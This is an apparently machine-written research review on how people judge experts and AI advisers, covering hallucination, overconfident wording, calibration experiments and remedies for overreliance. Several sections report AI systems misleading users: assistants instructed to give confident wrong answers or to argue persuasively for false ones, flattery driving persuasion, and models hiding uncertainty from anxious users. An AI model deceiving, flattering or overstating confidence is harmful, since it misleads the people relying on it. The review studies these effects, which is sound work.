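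Credentials are the easiest of these signs to use. They can be informative because they summarise the opinions of people who could examine a candidate's work. They are most useful for telling a trained pharmacist from an untrained person, and least useful for choosing between two experts with doctorates. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* adds that more experience does not necessarily make an expert more accurate.

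The mock jurors do not seem to have compared the experts' credentials as Goldman's novice should. When the biochemist had high credentials, the company's expert was equally qualified and spoke in equally technical language, yet the jurors thought it 96% likely that the biochemist was right about the cause of the cancer. When he had moderate credentials, and so was less qualified than the company's expert, they still put the probability at 49%. They may have found his evidence stronger in any case, or judged him largely on his own, since the company's expert was the same in every condition.

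Credentials also seem to matter less on social media. The systematic review *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* combined 16 estimates from ten papers and found that expertise made health claims there only 0.20 standard deviations more persuasive (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). The results varied widely between experiments.

Novices who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can still consider who is paying for it, and people do use this evidence. *The “Hired Gun” Effect* reports two experiments in which people disliked and disbelieved experts who received high fees and testified often. In a third experiment, this was most likely when the testimony was complex. Complex testimony can therefore make people more suspicious of an expert as well as more impressed.

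This suspicion is justified only if high fees are a reliable sign of bias. A company might pay an expert well because he says what it wants, or because he is the best in his field. If both sides pay their experts similar amounts, fees don't help a novice choose between them. She is also unlikely to notice a bias that a whole profession shares, because the experts' agreement will look like good evidence.

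Goldman is most hopeful about judging experts by their past records. A novice cannot check an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether the predicted eclipse happens. At that point, anyone can check a claim that only specialists could assess before. Similarly, a driver cannot judge why a mechanic thinks her alternator is failing, but she can tell whether the car starts after he replaces it.

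A novice needs many such results to tell a very good adviser from a fairly good one. Suppose her adviser is equally likely to be someone who is right 90% of the time or someone who is right 70% of the time. If he gets nine out of ten answers right, that record is about 3.2 times as likely from the better adviser, so she should be 76% sure that he is the better one. She may have to wait years for ten results, and some results never come. For example, no later event would show the jurors whether PCBs caused one particular worker's cancer.

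Experts' past records are therefore most useful to a novice when the answers become known, and their interests are most useful when only one expert has something to gain. Agreement and credentials are easy to find but hard to interpret without knowing how the field works. Of the five kinds of evidence, the experts' arguments should matter most, but she is usually least able to use them.

### Long videos and an assistant that stops being right

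Long material is slow to check even when the facts are simple. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. A typical question was how many suspects the authorities had charged. The answers were in YouTube videos, which lasted less than a minute for some participants and between one and five minutes for others.

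One group had only the videos. Two others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. In one of these groups, the assistant tried to answer correctly in all three rounds. In the other, it did so for two rounds, but in the third the researchers instructed it to give confident, plausible but wrong answers. Participants did not learn of the change until after the study.

In that last round, only about 20% of answers from people who had not watched the relevant part of the video were correct. The approximate results for long videos show how much it mattered whether people had watched that part.

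| Long videos | Correct after watching the relevant part | Correct without watching it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Assistant trying to be right | 93% | 85% |
| Assistant instructed to be wrong | 81% | 17% |

People chose whether to watch, so these differences do not isolate the effect of watching. Someone who skipped a video without an assistant may already have known the answer, while someone who skipped it with an assistant may not have. Careful participants may also have been more likely both to watch and to answer correctly. But the researchers assigned people to the three groups at random, and the misleading assistant also reduced accuracy overall.

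The researchers also assigned video length at random, which gives better evidence about its effect. People with the misleading assistant gave about 45% of their answers without watching the relevant part when the videos were short, and about 60% when they were long. In the last round, people without an assistant did this for about 22% of answers with short videos and 30% with long ones. Longer videos therefore discouraged people from looking at the evidence even when they had no assistant to offer an easy alternative.

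Some people did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of answers when the assistant was misleading and 7.9% when it was helpful. With long videos, they did so for 13.8% and 9.9%. The increase was smaller for long videos, as one would expect if checking them took more effort. Participants' confidence in their answers hardly differed between the groups, at around 4.5 on a five-point scale, so it did not reflect how much worse the answers had become.

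Trusting the assistant was reasonable at first. In the first two rounds with long videos, the assistant that later misled people was right about 93% of the time, while people without an assistant were right 86% of the time, even after watching the relevant part. A novice following Goldman's advice about past records would have trusted it too. Møller and colleagues attribute their results to the trust people built up before the assistant became unreliable, rather than to exposure to a deceptive assistant in general. About nine in ten of its answers were wrong in the last round, so checking even one against the video would probably have revealed the change.

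## Confident answers from AI systems

The assistant in the video experiment gave confident wrong answers because the researchers had told it to, but AI systems also do this without instruction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked only once would have seen a precise date and no sign that it was a guess. Researchers call a plausible but false statement like this a *hallucination*.

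Believing that date would be *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or trusting it with a decision it is not fit to make. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list assertive phrasing, citations and clear structure among the features that make language models resemble experts. They argue that people can mistake this polish for reliability.

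### Tests that reward guessing

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even if everything in the documents is true. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays don't. The researchers prove that the error rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

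The result assumes that the model is well calibrated, as models usually are at this stage. A system could avoid errors by answering only a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that systems seldom do this because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know".

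In a hypothetical example, two systems take a test of 100 questions, and each can reliably answer 60. The first replies "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 10 right.

| | System that abstains | System that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 60 | 70 |
| Score with one point off per error | 60 | 40 |

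A developer who compares only the scores that don't penalise wrong answers will prefer the second system, which gives 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

They propose telling the system in advance to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each error. The average value of an answer is then

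p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, an error should cost three points. (The paper prints two, which does not fit its own formula.)

This argument explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. A grader who checks only the date would give "probably 30 September" the same mark as "30 September". Tests of this kind give developers no reason to make a system add "probably", but they don't necessarily lower its score for doing so.

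### How raters' preferences shape wording

After pretraining, developers commonly adjust a model through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answer that raters choose. The developers then train the original model to produce answers that score highly.

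A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the finished system. In a standard version of the method, if d is the difference in score between a plain answer and a hedged one, then

share of raters who choose the plain answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

odds of a plain answer after training = odds before × e^(d/β)

The setting β determines how closely the trained model must stay to the original. Suppose 52% of raters prefer the plain answer, so that d is 0.08, and the original model gives plain and hedged answers equally often. If β is 0.02, training turns this slight preference into odds of about 55 to one, so the trained model gives the plain answer about 98% of the time.

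Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this effect in models from 2023 by comparing versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before and after training on human feedback. The earlier versions used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and the later versions did the reverse. The researchers also used an open-source reward model to score openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86.

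Zhou and colleagues then examined the rater choices used to train this reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts (2.72%, compared with 2.95%). In these data, raters disliked doubt but did not favour certainty, although *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes raters as often preferring confident, fluent answers.

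Raters' dislike of hedged answers may be partly justified. Zhou and colleagues compared texts that differed in content as well as wording, and if hedged answers are wrong more often, raters who check the facts will reject more of them. Raters who are short of time may also approve wrong answers that read well, since in several experiments people were worse at judging news when they were rushed.

An AI system can sound sure without saying "I'm certain." Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of answers from an imaginary assistant and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on about 90% of the answers that began with an expression of certainty, about 90% of the plain ones and about 10% of the hedged ones. Training that only removes hedges therefore also makes a system sound confident.

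Training on human feedback may also change the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that these probabilities matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

### Hedging in newer models

In 2023, models rarely hedged unless a prompt encouraged it. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. With an ordinary prompt, at most 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. With varied instructions, most of which asked the models to indicate how certain they were, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

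Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but still uses it consistently. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly:

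internal confidence = 1 − share of the repeated answers that contradict the statement

Averaging this over all the statements that contain "I think" gives the level of confidence the phrase stands for in that model's answers. Liu and Cohan used these averages to predict a model's confidence in new statements. The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 when the statements came from the same set of questions, and by 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from different sets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so "I think" may stand for a different level of confidence in an answer about history than in one about medicine.

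Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases differed little in meaning. The spread in confidence between phrases was only about 8% of the average. If every phrase stands for about 90% confidence, predicting 90% each time produces small errors, but a reader learns almost nothing from the choice of phrase.

Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order, partly because statements without any hedge stood apart from hedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged statements, the average correlation between rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen3 model. Readers may therefore do better to treat any hedge as a warning than to distinguish "probably" from "possibly".

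Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when they were uncertain, so their results do not show how often these models hedge without being asked. They also measured confidence by consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as fully confident. Newer models may behave differently.

Other recent research suggests that hedging remains rare. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models favour helpful and decisive answers over expressions of uncertainty. It also describes research from 2023 in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. In further work from 2025, models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was serious or the user sounded anxious, so a worried patient may get less information about risk than a calm one.

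### What a sure tone from an AI system is worth

Suppose an AI system sounds sure on 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. It is then only 1.06 times as likely to sound sure when it is right as when it is wrong. A reader who initially thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right should raise her estimate to 51% when the system sounds sure. If she treats the system like the human adviser described earlier, who sounded sure twice as often when he was right, she will raise it to 67%.

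| Chance that the answer is right, before considering tone | After a sure tone from this AI system | If the reader applies the human adviser's ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 67% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 94.7% |

Her error shrinks from about 15 percentage points to about 4 as the system's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, because there is less room for overconfidence when almost every answer is right. But it grows as a share of the risk. At 50% accuracy, a confident answer has a 49% chance of being wrong, and she estimates 33%. At 90% accuracy, the chance is 9.5%, and she estimates 5.3%, little more than half. She needs to judge that chance when deciding whether to check a claim about a drug interaction.

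She would learn more from hesitation by the same system. It sounds unsure on 5% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so a hedge should halve the odds that an answer is right and lower her estimate from 90% to 82%. But at 90% accuracy, the system would hedge on only about one answer in 18, and it would give nine out of ten wrong answers without hedging.

Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest that wording was about as informative in 2023 as it is in the invented example, at least when prompts encouraged models to express certainty or doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and those that expressed doubt 32% of the time. The odds of being right were therefore about 2.4 times as high with certainty, compared with 2.1 times in the invented example. A reader could learn something from the wording, but only if the system uses both kinds.

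### Internal confidence and readers' confidence

When a language model picks an answer, it assigns probabilities to the alternatives. These usually give some indication of whether the answer is right, but readers see only the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information is lost between the probabilities and the wording.

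In the two main experiments, 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

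They compared both kinds of confidence with the model's accuracy. *Calibration error* groups the answers by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share that were right|)

If readers are 80% confident in a group of answers and 55% of the answers are right, that group's gap is 0.25. The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

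| Model and measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
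| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.589, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32 under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, compared with a d′ of about 0.96 for GPT-3.5's internal confidence. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

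Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may have exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected GPT-4o's usual accuracy would therefore have seemed overconfident in it. The choice of questions would not explain why readers were so poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

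The second experiment varied whether the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and whether they gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer.

Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Length was therefore a cue with no measurable validity, but even a reader with a deadline could use it, because they could see it without reading the text.

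The instruction to sound unsure changed the reasons in the models' explanations as well as the tone. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to write a short, unsure explanation, it ended by recommending a different option. Readers may have responded to such contradictions as well as to phrases like "I am not sure".

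The matched results in the table come from the same experiment. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" when GPT-3.5's confidence was 65% or lower. No reader used a system whose wording always fitted. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these data, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would with new readers. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error averaged 0.203 and discrimination 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

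Judging the models better did not improve readers' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped readers notice doubtful answers, but they lacked the knowledge to correct them. The wording would be more useful to someone who can ask a pharmacist or look up the answer.

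Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write overconfident explanations even when their internal confidence is informative. One is that models are trained on raters' preferences, which may favour long and convincing text. The other is that a model generates its explanation after its answer, so the most probable continuation is text that supports that answer. If the second reason is right, a model could sound too sure even if its raters did not mind doubt.

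### Assistants that are always wrong

Readers who can't judge an answer from its wording might still learn from experience that a system is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations. Students answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

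On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often students then adopted the adviser's answer. In the third experiment, some students received only a single message with "the correct answer" and no reason.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Adviser right before | Adviser right half the time | Adviser wrong before |
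|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: single message | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: single message | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

When students received feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had been wrong, but without feedback the adviser's record made no significant difference. The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. In the first two experiments, the student was unsure about the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

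The conversations made students more confident without making them more accurate. On the last question of the first experiment, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Trust started high and fell only when feedback revealed mistakes. This resembles Tenney and colleagues' idea that people assume a speaker is well calibrated until they learn otherwise. In a fourth experiment, students trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% versus 65%).

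The experiments made it unusually hard to detect a bad adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had been confidently right on half of them and confidently wrong on the rest. An adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore both disagreed with the student half the time. In ordinary life, people are probably right about most things they feel sure of, so they can recognise a bad adviser by how often it contradicts them.

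Students without feedback rated the unreliable adviser as wrong more often than the reliable one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often on the last question. This gap between opinion and behaviour shows why it matters that Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues define overreliance by what people do rather than how they feel.

Even with feedback, a few confident mistakes can have lasting effects. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people played 50 rounds of a quiz with Marvin. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. In the first 20 rounds, Marvin gave one group five confident wrong answers and another group five hesitant right answers. In the remaining rounds, it sounded sure only when it was right. The group that had seen confident mistakes then made good decisions 86% of the time, compared with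 98% for the other group. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact difference is uncertain, but people seem to find it harder to relearn what a sure tone means than to learn that hesitation can be misplaced.

### Many claims or a sure tone

An AI system can produce a page of supporting claims in seconds, so it may persuade people by how much it tells them rather than by how sure it sounds. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by measuring whether belief changes when they vary the tone of an answer that gives no reasons, and when they add claims but keep the tone the same.

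Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment gives some support to both explanations. In a comparison that included answers with no reasons, surer wording raised readers' confidence. Longer explanations also raised it when the three levels of expressed certainty were equally common. But the longer explanations also contained more claims, so readers may have responded to the length or to the claims.

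In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a single message that sounded completely sure but gave no reasons changed the minds of 17% of students, compared with 42% for a conversation. A sure tone alone was therefore a weak way to change a confidently held belief. In the conversation, the adviser could also answer objections and pay compliments, so the number of claims does not fully explain the difference. Of the persuasive strategies that Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was most closely associated with success, which resembles the effect of sycophantic replies.

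Research on politics shows how persuasive AI systems can be, but it is harder to tell why. Jones and colleagues cite 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI systems matched political consultants and expert debaters. These comparisons don't separate the effect of tone from that of the amount of information, because an AI system may differ from a human expert in both. Jones and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Hackenburg and colleagues as an example of studies in which agreement changed by around 10 percentage points. In Jones and colleagues' own first experiment, the shift was 33 points. They suggest that it was larger because reasoning questions may suit the models' information-dense style, or because their students were unsure and therefore easier to persuade.

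The number of supporting claims is a useful cue only if a system can produce more of them for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a reader multiplies her odds that an answer is right by 1.2 for each supporting claim. Five claims would raise her estimate from 50% to 71%. But if the system produces five plausible claims for any answer, right or wrong, the count should not change her estimate.

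A reader who knows the subject can examine the claims instead of counting them. If she has a 10% chance of recognising each false claim, she has a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten. A longer argument for a wrong answer may therefore convince experts less and novices more. Jones and colleagues' results fit this idea. In conversations, advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but only if students were already confident about the question. Arguing for the truth gave no such advantage in single messages, which contained nothing to examine.

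### Advisers backed by an organisation

Many people encounter AI advisers on the website of an airline, hospital or employer, where the organisation's name may act as a further cue to credibility. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*) reviewed research on how people deal with errors in such settings. They found few direct studies, and most of their evidence comes from related tasks such as quizzes and AI-assisted searches. It is still unclear how much a well-known name adds to people's trust.

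Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that researchers often combine. A customer may suspect that an answer is wrong, check it, and then decide whether to act on it. Nearly all the studies measured the last step, and few measured the first two directly. Studies that measure only the last step cannot show whether a customer who followed a wrong answer never doubted it or checked it and missed the error.

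In one reviewed experiment, explanations made people rate answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers. Across the research, explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to accuracy. People who used a language model to look up information about cars enjoyed the experience more than people who used an ordinary search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate.

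A more accurate system does not always lead to better decisions either. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which members of the public used leading AI models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. These participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did on their own, and no more often than people who used their usual sources.

A confident answer could be more trustworthy because the organisation behind it can lose money if the answer is wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

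As with the used-car dealer, though, customers have to discover enough of a chatbot's errors and complain about them before liability gives the organisation a reason to make the chatbot express doubt.

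## Ways to reduce reliance on misleading cues

There are three ways to make a confident wrong answer less misleading. The adviser could sound sure only when he is likely to be right, which makes his confidence a better guide to accuracy. The listener could give his tone less weight, or she could get better at judging the answer itself. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on advice from AI systems and on repeated statements.

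A remedy that makes people doubt wrong answers may also make them doubt right ones. Rejecting or ignoring good advice is called *underreliance*. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues write that this can happen when people overestimate their own ability or distrust a machine because of its past mistakes.

The invented patient accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Suppose she reads a general warning that advisers make mistakes, and it makes her more cautious without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones. If her threshold moves by 0.3, she accepts about 71% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones. The warning does more good than harm only if

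share of answers that are wrong × drop in acceptance of wrong answers × harm of believing one > share that are right × drop in acceptance of right answers × harm of rejecting one

The warning slightly benefits the person who receives it if half of the answers are wrong and believing a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one. But if nine in ten answers are right, then out of every hundred answers she rejects eight or nine more right ones and believes about one fewer wrong one. The warning is then worthwhile only if believing a wrong answer does at least about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

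### Showing how sure an AI system is

Developers can have a system express doubt in words or numbers. Kim and colleagues studied verbal hedges in 2024. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of research as showing that opening an answer with "I'm not sure, but" can reduce overreliance.

Warren and colleagues showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Each verdict came with the system's certainty as a percentage and two documents that people could open on the same screen. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents.

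People used 62.6% of the verdicts with more than 50% certainty and 46.5% of those with less. However, the researchers had chosen the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. In this experiment, the percentage therefore didn't indicate whether a verdict was right, yet it shifted people's decisions by 16 percentage points. A developer who displays poorly calibrated percentages may be adding another misleading cue.

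Readers may also take the system's "31% certainty" that the windmill claim was false to mean that the claim was probably true. But Warren and colleagues based certainty on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. If certainty is one minus the entropy in bits, for example, 31% certainty corresponds to a probability of about 81% that the claim is false.

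The table shows how often people used right and wrong verdicts. The values of d′ and c are approximate.

| Shown with the verdict | Used when right | Used when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Certainty and explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Certainty and explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

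Explaining the uncertainty reduced the use of wrong verdicts by 3.4 points and the use of right ones by 1.4 points, compared with showing certainty alone. The three groups did not differ significantly, so these reductions may be due to chance. Some participants found the explanations confusing.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes this experiment, distinguishes explanations that people find plausible from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give readers unjustified confidence. An account of a model's doubts therefore has to be faithful as well as easy to read.

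Probabilities can also make people reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's probability for each option, an explanation by the model or an explanation by a human expert. The last column of the table estimates how accurate people would be if the AI were right 90% of the time and they responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the study.

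| Shown to participants | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 59.0% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 65.1% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 85.0% |

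With probabilities, people corrected 7.5 percentage points more of the AI's mistakes but agreed with 7.5 points fewer of its right answers. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, their accuracy fell slightly. It would fall further with a more accurate AI. Each group had only 20 people, so the small differences between the first two rows may be due to chance.

### Judging accuracy at first reading

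Researchers can use the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements more believable, to test whether people can give a cue less weight. In many experiments, participants first read statements for some other purpose, such as rating how interesting they are. If they judge whether the statements are true instead, repetition may not make the statements more believable later. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found that a focus on accuracy prevented the effect for advertising claims, whether people saw a lot of advertising or little.

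*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports a similar benefit for people who review online posts for a living, who are also susceptible to the effect. In surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, participants who had first rated false COVID-19 headlines for interest later judged those headlines 4.4% and 7.0% more accurate, respectively, than new false ones.

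These instructions counter a fairly small effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small-study effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with the half a standard deviation Dechêne and colleagues reported in 2010. The instructions people received at first reading partly explained why the effect varied between studies.

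Judging accuracy early can also make people too sceptical. In *When Repetition Fails to Increase Perceived Truth*, Isenbart and Nadarevic found that people who had judged statements at first reading later rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. The researchers' proposed explanation did not account for this drop. They had suspected that people stick to a rating they remember, but become suspicious of a statement they recognise if they have forgotten their rating. People did tend to stick to their earlier ratings.

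If the drop affects true statements too, people will reject some good information just because they have heard it before. People who stick to their earlier ratings may also go on believing a claim they wrongly accepted at first. And people have to judge the claim when they first meet it, which is difficult with an advertisement that plays while they are cooking.

Warnings are easier to add, but they may only weaken a cue's effect, as with the rhyming sayings and the known liar's statements. According to the meta-analysis of the illusory truth effect, the size of that effect also depends partly on signs of whether a statement is true.

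A warning about a particular false claim should reduce belief in true claims less than a general warning does. It can also help readers tell true claims from false ones if whoever issues it is usually right. A general warning doesn't identify which claims to doubt, so it may only make readers more reluctant to believe any claim, as in the patient's case.

### Prompts that force people to reflect

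Designers can add a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer, such as giving a reason why the AI might be wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, people often found the most effective steps frustrating or complicated.

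Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing prompts with 214 people, who each reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, and the error carried over into the draft. After a first look, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. One group answered both prompts, and another only clicked "Proceed".

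People who answered the what-if prompt accepted flawed work most often and were less accurate overall than people without a prompt. Those who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often. The difference in overreliance between these two groups was significant, but no group with a prompt differed significantly from the group without one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the type of prompt matters than that prompts help at all.

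Looking for assumptions did not seem to make people reject good work. Participants given the assumptions prompt had the lowest rate of finding fault with sound drafts, and those without a prompt had the highest, although these differences were not significant either. The assumptions prompt may have had an unfair advantage. It offered possible assumptions written by GPT-4o, which could have drawn attention to the error, whereas the what-if prompt used a fixed template.

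A statistical model in the paper's appendix makes the results harder to interpret. After adjusting for the tasks and for participants' traits, it estimates accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if prompt. This order is the reverse of that in the raw data, and the paper does not explain why.

One possible explanation is that the model counted mistakes instead of correct answers. That would also explain why people were less accurate on flawed drafts in the raw data but more accurate on them in the model. In that case, the assumptions prompt would have produced 67% accuracy, compared with 48% for no prompt. But if the published estimates are correct, the prompt that seemed best led to the lowest accuracy.

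*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style of advice can encourage reflection. The 98 participants judged 40 claims and could ask for advice in one of eight styles. The direct style gave the most important evidence, another explained the reasoning step by step, and the Socratic style asked questions. For the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, the Socratic adviser mentioned Knight's role at Nike and asked how the two companies were connected.

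People took 18.3 seconds longer per claim with the Socratic style than with the direct style, and 11.7 seconds longer with the step-by-step style. Accuracy rose by about 22 percentage points after people read the step-by-step advice, but the Socratic advice did not significantly improve it. People's favourite style, which added distracting details, did not significantly improve accuracy either. Confidence rose with every style, including those that did not significantly improve accuracy.

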